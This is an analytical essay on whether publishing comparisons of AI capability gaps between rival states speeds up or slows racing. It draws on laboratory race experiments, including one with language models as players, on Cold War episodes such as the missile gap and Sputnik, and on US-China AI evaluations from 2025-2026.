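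The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so players had no reason to let a careful rival win. In this respect the game resembles a race at maximum enmity.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the two studies are not independent. Seven models each played 30 two-player races, with the same model running both companies, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

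They also fitted a statistical model to each group's later choices, to see which facts about the race best predicted an Unsafe choice:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Strongest predictor of later Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
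| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but its choices depended on different factors. A rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The model was therefore not a good stand-in for human players, despite the similar average.

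People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Claude Opus 5 used only two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A simple classifier correctly labelled 97% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's sequences but only a third of the human ones, because people played in ways that resembled several different models.

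Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall rate of one in three suggests that it also held back at 60%. Two identical players would follow the same pattern if they had to agree on always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe, because mutual racing leaves both better off only at the lowest risk. Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, so its restraint isn't evidence of how it would treat a different rival, and two governments can't count on reasoning alike.

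The theory does not describe people much better. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players copy the strategies that earn most. At its main setting, the simulation predicts that players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People chose Unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time at all three risk levels. The simulation comes closest to the human data when the pressure to copy successful strategies is 200 times weaker and random changes of strategy are more common. With those changes it may describe noisy human play, but it does little to test what drives people's choices.

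Pham and colleagues warn that a model can produce a valid move without understanding the game. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the seven understood the game.

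The wording of the game also mattered. Under the same rules, Qwen chose Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time, depending on the story that framed them. Telling a model that its executive was bold or cautious changed some models' rates of Unsafe choices by nearly 100 percentage points. In people, results on the gambling task had almost no relation to play (a correlation of −0.015). Language models' predictions of how a government would react to a rival's score might therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the behavior of governments.

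In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last if the prompt did not describe its executive, as would be expected if companies feared falling behind. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often than laggards, 63% to 50%. The researchers suspect that this reversal occurs because companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to take the lead, the same problem as in the human experiment.

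### Patent races and rank tournaments

Neither study discussed so far can show whether people slow down when they discover a large gap. Economists have tested a related prediction about patent races, that a visible lead discourages the laggard. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race in the laboratory and found only limited support for the theory.

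Most of the predicted links between investment and the gap between players did not appear. Leaders did not invest more than close followers, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more as they neared the finish, as the theory predicts, but investment tended to rise with a player's progress in general, so the theory might not be the reason.

If laboratory players do not drop out as the theory predicts, even though quitting loses them only a prize, a state that fears domination seems even less likely to give up on learning that it scores 40 to its rival's 90. However, the evidence covers only how hard people compete, not how careful they are.

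Other experiments do link competition with risk. Fernández Domingos and Han review research showing that people in tournaments, where pay depends on rank, often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. They add that the effect depends on the details of the contest, how people have done before, and where they stand. This supports the prediction that a desperate laggard will gamble, though gambling in these tournaments usually threatens only the gambler's own earnings.

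### Bargaining with hidden costs

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested Fearon's two explanations for war, hidden information and shifting power, by varying what players knew and whether they could bind themselves to a deal.

Participants played the leaders of two countries, A and B, dividing a prize of 10 points worth 50 cents each, and met a new opponent in every round. A proposed a division, and B chose whether to accept it or fight. In the first stage, the countries were equally strong, so a war would have given each half of the prize. In the second stage, A grew stronger and could take 7 points by fighting, leaving 3 for B. A war cost each side 2 points at either stage.

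In some games, A's first proposal was binding. In others, A could demand more after it became stronger, which gave B a good reason to fight early. Fighting at once was worth 3 points to B. By the second stage, B could get only 1 point from a war (3 less the cost of 2), so A could offer it just 1.

Quek also told some players how much war would cost their opponent. The others knew only their own cost and that their opponent's was between 0 and 4 points.

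Conflict rose sharply when A could revise its demand, but hiding the cost of war made no significant difference. The theory predicts part of this second result. If A could revise its demand, both well-informed and badly informed players should have fought, so hiding information could not have increased conflict. The result therefore offers only limited reassurance to governments that can't see everything about their rivals.

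The binding games offered a better test, but Quek's numbers make it a weak one. The instructions in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* set every player's actual cost at 2, whatever the opponent believed. If A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 4, its best demand is 6 or 7 points, each worth 5.4 on average. A country B with a cost of 2 could get only 3 from a war, so it had no reason to refuse either demand. Players who followed the theory exactly would have avoided war with or without the hidden information.

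The larger limitation for judging an exchange of AI test scores is that Quek hid how much war would cost but never hid how strong the countries were, which test scores would reveal. All players knew that the two sides began equally strong and that A was about to pull ahead.

The experiment supports one worry about repeated exchanges of scores. Among people who knew that power was about to shift, those who could not hold their rival to a promise fought much more often than those who could. Quek also examined Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War and found that they were consistent with this result. But because every group knew about the coming shift, the experiment can't show whether ignorance would have kept the peace.

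### The same race with the rival's position shown or hidden

The most direct test of the disagreement about transparency would have pairs run the same race under different information conditions. Some pairs would see both sides' progress, some only their own, and some neither until the end. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among their suggested extensions for future experiments, and their game, with a few changes, would be a natural place to start.

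Even if a rival's choices were hidden, a player who saw its progress could work out how often it chose Unsafe. An Unsafe choice adds exactly half a step more than a Safe one, so a rival that has moved 7 steps in five rounds must have chosen Unsafe four times. The experimenter would have to make each step partly random to keep pairs who saw only a rival's position from also learning about its safety effort. People in the original experiment seem to have reacted more reliably to a rival's choices than to its position.

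Players would also need random head starts. If a coin toss put one player three steps ahead, that lead would no longer be a sign of recklessness, and the experimenter could compare pairs that start close together with pairs that start far apart. A setback for either player should wipe out both players' earnings, so that each has a stake in the other's caution.

The rule for picking a winner should vary too. In the original game, a player who is half a step ahead always wins, which makes the race as decisive as it can be. A second version could use a lottery in which a small lead only slightly raises the chance of winning. Running both versions with positions shown and with positions hidden would test whether the effect of visibility reverses depending on how decisive the race is, as Emery-Xu and colleagues predict.

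Such an experiment would be cheap. The original paid participants at most £7 each, and the difference between its 10% and 60% groups was about a third of a standard deviation. An experimenter would need about 135 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and somewhat more because partners influence each other.

The reactions of players who start far behind and can see the gap would matter most. If they chose Safe more often than players who could not see the gap, the experiment would support the hope that proving a wide gap calms a race. If they gambled more, disclosure would have made laggards more dangerous, even though the players were strangers competing for £2.

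## Historical evidence from satellites, missiles and the atomic bomb

Players in the laboratory risked only a few pounds, whereas governments in the Second World War and the Cold War had to guess a rival's strength when the stakes were as high as any that AI might bring. Some researchers have used this historical record to compare many pairs of states and test whether better-informed ones fight less. Others have studied a few races closely to see what each side did when it learned whether it was ahead or behind.

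### Do better-informed states fight less?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied serious militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, meaning confrontations in which one state threatens or uses force against the other and many people die. A pair was less likely to have such a dispute if either state owned reconnaissance satellites. This difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large, and the link was strongest if both states owned them.

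The two political scientists think satellites work by taking away surprise. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they point out that most spying fails once the target knows about it, but satellites keep working. A state planning an invasion therefore knows that its victim will see the tanks gathering, and the victim has less reason to strike first out of fear. They add that a state with a secret advantage is tempted to attack, while a state with an advantage that everyone can see, and nobody can easily undo, usually wins concessions without a war.

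The first countries to acquire satellites, however, were among the world's most powerful states, not a random sample. Early and Gartzke's result holds after they account for material power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but the effect of satellites is hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each had the bomb before they had reconnaissance satellites, and nuclear-armed states have other reasons to avoid bloody wars with each other.

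Russia's invasion of Ukraine soon tested their argument. In January 2022, they wrote for the political science site Good Authority that satellites had made Russian aggression against Ukraine more difficult, and that the size of the invasion Russia would need without surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month, in full view. Afterwards they wrote for 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, and that satellite photographs had helped Ukraine's defenders and sped up sanctions. One war doesn't overturn a sixty-year pattern. But before the invasion, many observers who could see the Russian columns still suspected that Putin was bluffing, because photographs of an army don't show what its government intends.

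Reed argues in *Information, Power, and War* (2003) that uncertainty is greatest when two states are about equally strong, and finds that militarised conflict becomes more likely as states approach equality. To see why equality might matter, suppose that a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that it could misjudge its rival's strength by 20% either way. A state ten times as strong as its rival would put its chance of winning between 89% and 93%, while a state equal to its rival would put it between 45% and 56%. The same error therefore leaves about three times as much room for disagreement when the two sides are equal.

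The weak point of this evidence is that researchers cannot observe how uncertain governments were, and equal states may fight for other reasons. *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) suggests one. Differences in capability between neighbouring states hardly change over time, so the causes of equality date from when those states formed. Two countries that emerged from the same collapsing empire, for example, might be about equally strong and also disagree about their border. Controlling for any one of several measures of the conditions in which states formed removes the statistical relationship between equality and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. The study also finds no relationship between equality and war.

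This does not refute the theory of hidden strength, but it undermines much of Reed's evidence for it. It also weakens the case that close rivals are especially likely to go to war. Close rivals might still rush their weapons programmes, a different danger that data on disputes do not measure.

Research on arms races is also divided. Emery-Xu and colleagues review work by Wallace, who found around 1980 that war often followed rapid arming, and by Horn, who found in 1987 that brief bursts of arming did not raise the risk of war. Sample concluded in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not. If that exception applies to AI, two hostile states could race hard without fighting, and the main danger would be carelessness.

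### The atomic bomb

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, but nobody in Washington knew how far the Germans had got.

The German army decided in early 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project just as the American effort was becoming large. The United States had no firm evidence of the German decision until November 1944, when investigators following the Allied armies found physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

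Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the American haste to uncertainty about Germany's bomb project, and Einstein's later regrets support this view. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the remark as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier, but they cite *Newsweek*.

In the race models, a leader that finds its rival far behind has room to slow down and take care. The Manhattan Project did neither. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but his colleagues went on. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested the first bomb that July, the day before President Harry Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and dropped two on Japan in August. By the time the news about the German bomb effort arrived,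 the American government had a war with Japan to finish and a future rival in the Soviet Union.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the July 1945 test as a sign that the team put speed before caution. But they also report that the team had already shown such a disaster to be improbable. Germany, the competitor, had also surrendered by then. The test is therefore weak evidence that competition made anyone skip a necessary check.

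In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a weapon would be ready, and the US government sharply increased funding for the bomb project, whose cost reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. This fits the prediction that states push harder when they think effort will reliably win the race.

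Physicists still published their results in the early years, but this is weak evidence of greater caution. Publishing is a poor measure of safety, since some physicists wanted to stop publishing to keep dangerous knowledge from Hitler.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies supplied far better information, first from Britain and later from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The Soviet programme nevertheless stayed small during the war. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but he did not give the Soviet one top priority until two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

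### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) his country had, claiming that its factories were turning them out "like sausages". These missiles could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the exaggeration as an attempt to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete and should accept Soviet demands.

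The Americans believed much of it and built faster. By 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Underestimating Soviet forces seemed worse than overestimating them, since it might lose a war rather than waste money.

Checking the claim took years. American U-2 aircraft photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956. The photographs showed little sign of a large missile force, but there could still have been missiles in the areas the aircraft had missed. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. President Dwight Eisenhower then halted the flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, and the government turned to satellites. The first twelve attempts of the Corona satellite programme failed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites,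 Spy*. Corona began to return photographs in August 1960.

By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number of Soviet missiles at four, against 40 American ones, so the missile gap favored the United States.

The correction did not stop the build-up. By their count, the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, 25 times as many as when it learned that it was ahead. John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the country was falling behind. The Minuteman, a cheaper missile designed for mass production, was about to enter service, and Air Force leaders wanted thousands. Some officials also valued a large lead for its own sake. Fear of a Soviet lead had helped to create factories, budgets and promises to voters, which remained after the fear subsided.

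This is the most discouraging of the cases for anyone hoping that accurate comparisons would slow an AI race, because the information was good, the leading state believed it, and the gap was large. The information may still have prevented something worse, because a government that kept believing the Soviets had hundreds of missiles might have built many more of its own or considered striking first.

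### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik I, on the same type of rocket it had developed as an ICBM. Each government already knew that the other had a satellite programme. Senior American officials expected a Soviet launch but underestimated how soon it would come, and Eisenhower had given the American satellite project, Vanguard, a low priority.

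After Sputnik, Eisenhower hurried the American satellite programme. In December 1957 a Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. The first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, on a rocket built by an Army team that the government had passed over in 1955. Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA, the same year. Sputnik's public demonstration of Soviet capability had clearly sped up the American programme, and the December failure is consistent with the idea that haste led to cut corners.

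Sputnik changed public opinion more than it changed official estimates. The satellite passing overhead convinced ordinary Americans that Soviet rockets could reach them and made Khrushchev's boasts about missiles sound plausible. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that gave him reason to doubt a large Soviet lead, but he kept them secret, so he could not use them to answer his critics or reassure voters.

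The launch proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America. It did not show how many such rockets existed or how quickly crews could fire them, which is what would matter in a war. The rocket, the R-7, was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed only a handful.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of business leaders that the American nuclear force was far stronger than the Soviet one. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

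The Kennedy administration wanted Khrushchev to hear the speech. For three years he had threatened to end Western rights in Berlin, and his supposed lead in missiles had given the threat weight. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too. His allies and everyone else learned this at the same time.

There is little evidence that Roswell Gilpatric's October 1961 speech calmed Khrushchev. He had withdrawn his latest deadline over Berlin four days earlier, so the speech cannot have caused that concession. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin the following week.

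In May 1962 the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Historians disagree about whether the speech contributed to this decision. Those who think it did point to the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but plenty of shorter-range missiles, and the 40 launchers it planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled the number that could hit the United States. On this view, once Khrushchev's bluff had been exposed, putting missiles in Cuba was his quickest way to gain some of the strength he had claimed.

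Others think Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. The Soviet Union also sent about 40,000 troops, and many of their weapons were suited to fighting off a landing. In his memoirs, Khrushchev mentions both the defence of Cuba and the balance of power.

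Even if the balance was his main reason, the speech may have had only a small part in the decision. In the seven months between the two, American missiles in Turkey became operational and the United States resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States would also have kept counting Soviet missiles by satellite if Gilpatric had said nothing. Public exposure could plausibly have made Khrushchev more impatient to close the gap, but the sequence of events alone cannot establish that it did.

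The longer-term reaction is less disputed. The Soviet Union spent a decade catching up, whereas a laggard in a patent race might have dropped out on learning that its rival was so far ahead and knew it. The Soviet Union built ICBMs rapidly through the later 1960s, and by 1970 it had more of them than the United States.

### Testing the two-by-two table

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with a table of four historical cases, sorted by whether the gap between the laggard and a capable leader was small or large and whether capabilities were private or public. Their model suggests that a laggard takes more risk when the gap is small and capabilities are public, or when the gap is large and capabilities are private.

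| Case | Gap | Information | Laggard's risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM race | Large | Private | High | The supposed laggard was really ahead |
| Space race | Small | Public | High | Many Americans thought the gap was large |
| South Africa's nuclear programme | Small | Private | Low | No comparable rival was racing against it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low | Several states had closer rivals than the superpowers |

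The ICBM race fits the private-information case only loosely. In that case, the model's states are unsure of their rival's strength but not mistaken about it, whereas the US Air Force held a specific but false belief about Soviet strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims, but it could not have done so with four missiles. An honest count would have shown that the Americans were ahead, and they kept building after they learned this.

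The gap in the space race looks small in hindsight, because the United States launched its own satellite only four months after Sputnik. But nobody knew that in October 1957, when many Americans believed the Soviets had a commanding lead. If the case counts as a large and visible gap, it contradicts the table, because the Americans sped up. The satellite and missile cases are also hard to treat as separate evidence, because the same type of Soviet rocket was behind both and alarm over Sputnik added to the fear of a missile gap.

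South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, though all six were simpler fission bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that no rival raced to match the programme because none knew how far it had got. But South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known, and a country with six weapons was far behind the superpowers, which had tens of thousands.

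In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American photographs confirmed the finding, and South Africa abandoned the planned test under Western pressure. In this case a rival's satellites slowed a weapons programme because governments much stronger than South Africa could act on the evidence.

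The treaty case is the broadest. The argument is that states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, see that racing would be futile, and accept civilian technology instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil as states that could build weapons but are unwilling to risk a race, and North Korea as one hostile enough to try. Many states had other reasons to abstain, including an ally's promise of protection and the cost of a programme. Secrecy also remains common among the nuclear powers, and some publish little about their stockpiles.

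Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programmes outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s, and each worried more about the other than about the United States or the Soviet Union. They were roughly level, and they ended the rivalry by opening their facilities. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In this case, a small gap in capabilities and growing openness accompanied restraint, but both countries had also replaced military rulers with civilian ones in the 1980s, which may explain more than the inspections do.

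The model also doesn't match the table because it is about carelessness, while the evidence for the ICBM and space races is mostly about how fast the United States built and launched rockets. A state can build many missiles without being careless, or be careless while building only a few.

Elsewhere in their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the danger of hidden slowdowns in the model better than any of the four in the table. In 1979, which they misdate as 1982, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put speed ahead of safety partly because they feared that the United States would catch up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries had joined a treaty banning them. But the treaty had no inspectors, so a Soviet scientist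 who doubted the American promise had no way to check it.

### How the information arrived

How a state learned about its rival seems to have mattered as much as the size of the gap between them. Hiroshima and Sputnik were public demonstrations, and both sped up the rival's efforts. In each case the rival already knew a good deal, but its leaders found it much harder to give those efforts low priority once everyone had seen the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states may also use demonstrations to deter rivals, and give the first American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests as examples. The American test of November 1952 did not deter the Soviet test nine months later, nor did it start the Soviet work, which had begun long before.

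Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect on the American programme, and at first they cost him much less. Fearon's argument that mere announcements change nothing does not quite fit this episode, probably because Sputnik had made the announcements believable. The bluff then hurt the Soviet Union by provoking a richer country into a build-up that the Soviets could not yet match. A state that exaggerates its AI systems would run the same risk, especially after an impressive public demonstration.

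Regular observation that both sides accepted has a better record. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and they relied mainly on satellites to check compliance. Satellites made such an agreement possible because neither state had to admit inspectors. But the agreement came more than a decade after the first successful Corona satellite flight, once the Soviet Union had caught up and neither side could expect a lasting lead.

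The agreement also left a large gap, because it did not limit warheads. Satellites could count launchers but could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to fit several to a single missile. Limiting something outsiders can measure encourages competitors to improve in ways that outsiders cannot measure, and this could also happen if states agreed to cap a particular AI test score.

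### Why a few cases cannot settle the question

Emery-Xu and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, and the cases don't amount to a test. The table has one case for each combination of gap and information, so any difference between two cases could come from the many other ways they differ. Reclassifying a single case, such as the space race, from a small gap to a large one would break the pattern.

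Researchers who can choose their cases can easily find ones that fit the theory. Suppose the theory were worthless, and every race was equally likely to turn out risky or safe whatever the states knew. A researcher who could choose from five races for each of the four combinations would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one fitting case for every combination. Real researchers choose more carefully, but they also know how each race ended before they decide whether the gap was small or large.

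Most of the evidence also comes from the Cold War. The missile race, the space race and the Cuban crisis involved the same two hostile governments and, for part of the time, the same leaders. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how rivals that trade heavily with each other, as the United States and China do, would react to learning where they stand.

Secrecy also biases the set of cases historians can study. They can examine South Africa's bombs in detail because its president, F. W. de Klerk, announced in 1993 that the country had built and dismantled them. A government that secretly started and abandoned a programme, and never told anyone, would be missing from every comparison, including those meant to test whether secrecy is safe.

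## Reactions to published AI comparisons since 2025

American officials needed years and many failed satellite launches to learn how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Government institutes and private groups now publish estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI, and officials and company heads have reacted to them publicly since early 2025.

### How large the published gaps are

Most evaluators give the capability gap in months. They find an older leading model that scored about as well as the model they are testing and count the time between the two releases, so the figure covers only released models.

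The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

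CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro the following spring and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. It also gave each model an overall rating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

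In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's June model matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of six months, and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks, a lag of four months.

Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

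GLM-5.2 and K3 are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeats the British institute's separate estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber tasks by four to seven months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months. Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, people often treat these figures as the gap between China and the United States.

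By autumn, estimates disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models was closing. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from 5 October that the top Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a public ranking, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might widen to nine months. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% behind by Bloomberg's method.

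| Date | Evaluator | Compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek and US models | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models and the frontier | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models in cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
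| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | 3% |

In any of these months, a government could have found an official or respected figure to support a claim that its lead was safe, or that it was disappearing.

### The shock of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

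American leaders reacted to R1 in different ways. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that DeepSeek's previous model had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that this made chip export controls more important.

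Altman's promise is a very direct example of a leader saying it would speed up because a rival looked close, but it is hard to find evidence that OpenAI did. The company released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away.

Spending is a similar case. In early February, after R1's release, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon said about $100 billion, mostly for AI. But Microsoft had already announced an $80 billion plan on 3 January. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a data-centre project meant to cost up to $500 billion, the day after R1's release, so they must have negotiated it earlier. At most, this shows that R1 did not persuade these companies to spend less, although some investors had expected it to when they sold Nvidia's shares.

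In April 2025 Washington tightened chip controls by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. But officials had been discussing this step since the Biden administration, and the Trump administration reversed it in July.

There is less evidence about safety, the subject of the race models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models for dangers, instead of the months they once had, and that people close to the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The pressure came from American companies as well as DeepSeek, so OpenAI would have felt it even without R1.

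R1's release was news about cost as well as capability. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes R1 as more cost-effective than similar American models. Investors who learned that good AI could be cheap had a reason to sell Nvidia shares even if the capability gap had not changed, so the fall in Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of how alarmed people were about the gap.

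### When the news was reassuring

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to CAISI's September 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek trailed far behind. He promised continued American leadership and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He did not suggest that the lead gave the United States room to be more careful, which is one way a visible lead could calm a race.

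The setting explains some of this. Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. Lutnick's department houses CAISI and administers export controls. His statement was partly an advertisement for American products, aimed at customers choosing between suppliers. One would not expect a commerce secretary to call for more safety testing on such an occasion.

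In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. This later decision does look like that of a country relaxed about its lead, since a government that thinks it is far ahead can sell its rival good equipment with less worry. But the administration also wanted a share of the revenue, a calmer trade relationship with Beijing, and Chinese customers who depended on American chips. Even if the American lead made the sale easier, it relaxed Washington's policy towards China without slowing American development.

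### Kimi K3 and the crackdown of autumn 2026

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broad ranking of text models, at a much lower price. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that American labs were "clearly worried". He cited the fact that their chief executives were lobbying Washington against open-weight models, which they would hardly bother to do if the models posed no threat (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Mozilla has long supported open software, which may colour his view, but lobbying is stronger evidence of worry than a remark because it takes more effort.

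The joint British and American test followed a week after the release and showed K3 well behind in cyber tasks. The day before, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) had described Chinese advances as putting intense pressure on American companies and leaving US policy at a crossroads. The test does not seem to have changed that tone. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index as newer models came out, but the Korea Times article reporting this had a headline about China closing the gap.

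A series of official measures followed:

- On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.
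- On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It found that their near-frontier performance, low cost and adaptability were winning American users, and recommended building an American open-weight alternative.

The November chip rules have had measurable, or nearly measurable, effects. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity because Chinese customers can no longer rent it. Both effects concern China, the trailing state, whose development the rules were meant to slow. American developers have not visibly sped up or slowed down in response to the House report, which appeared only days earlier.

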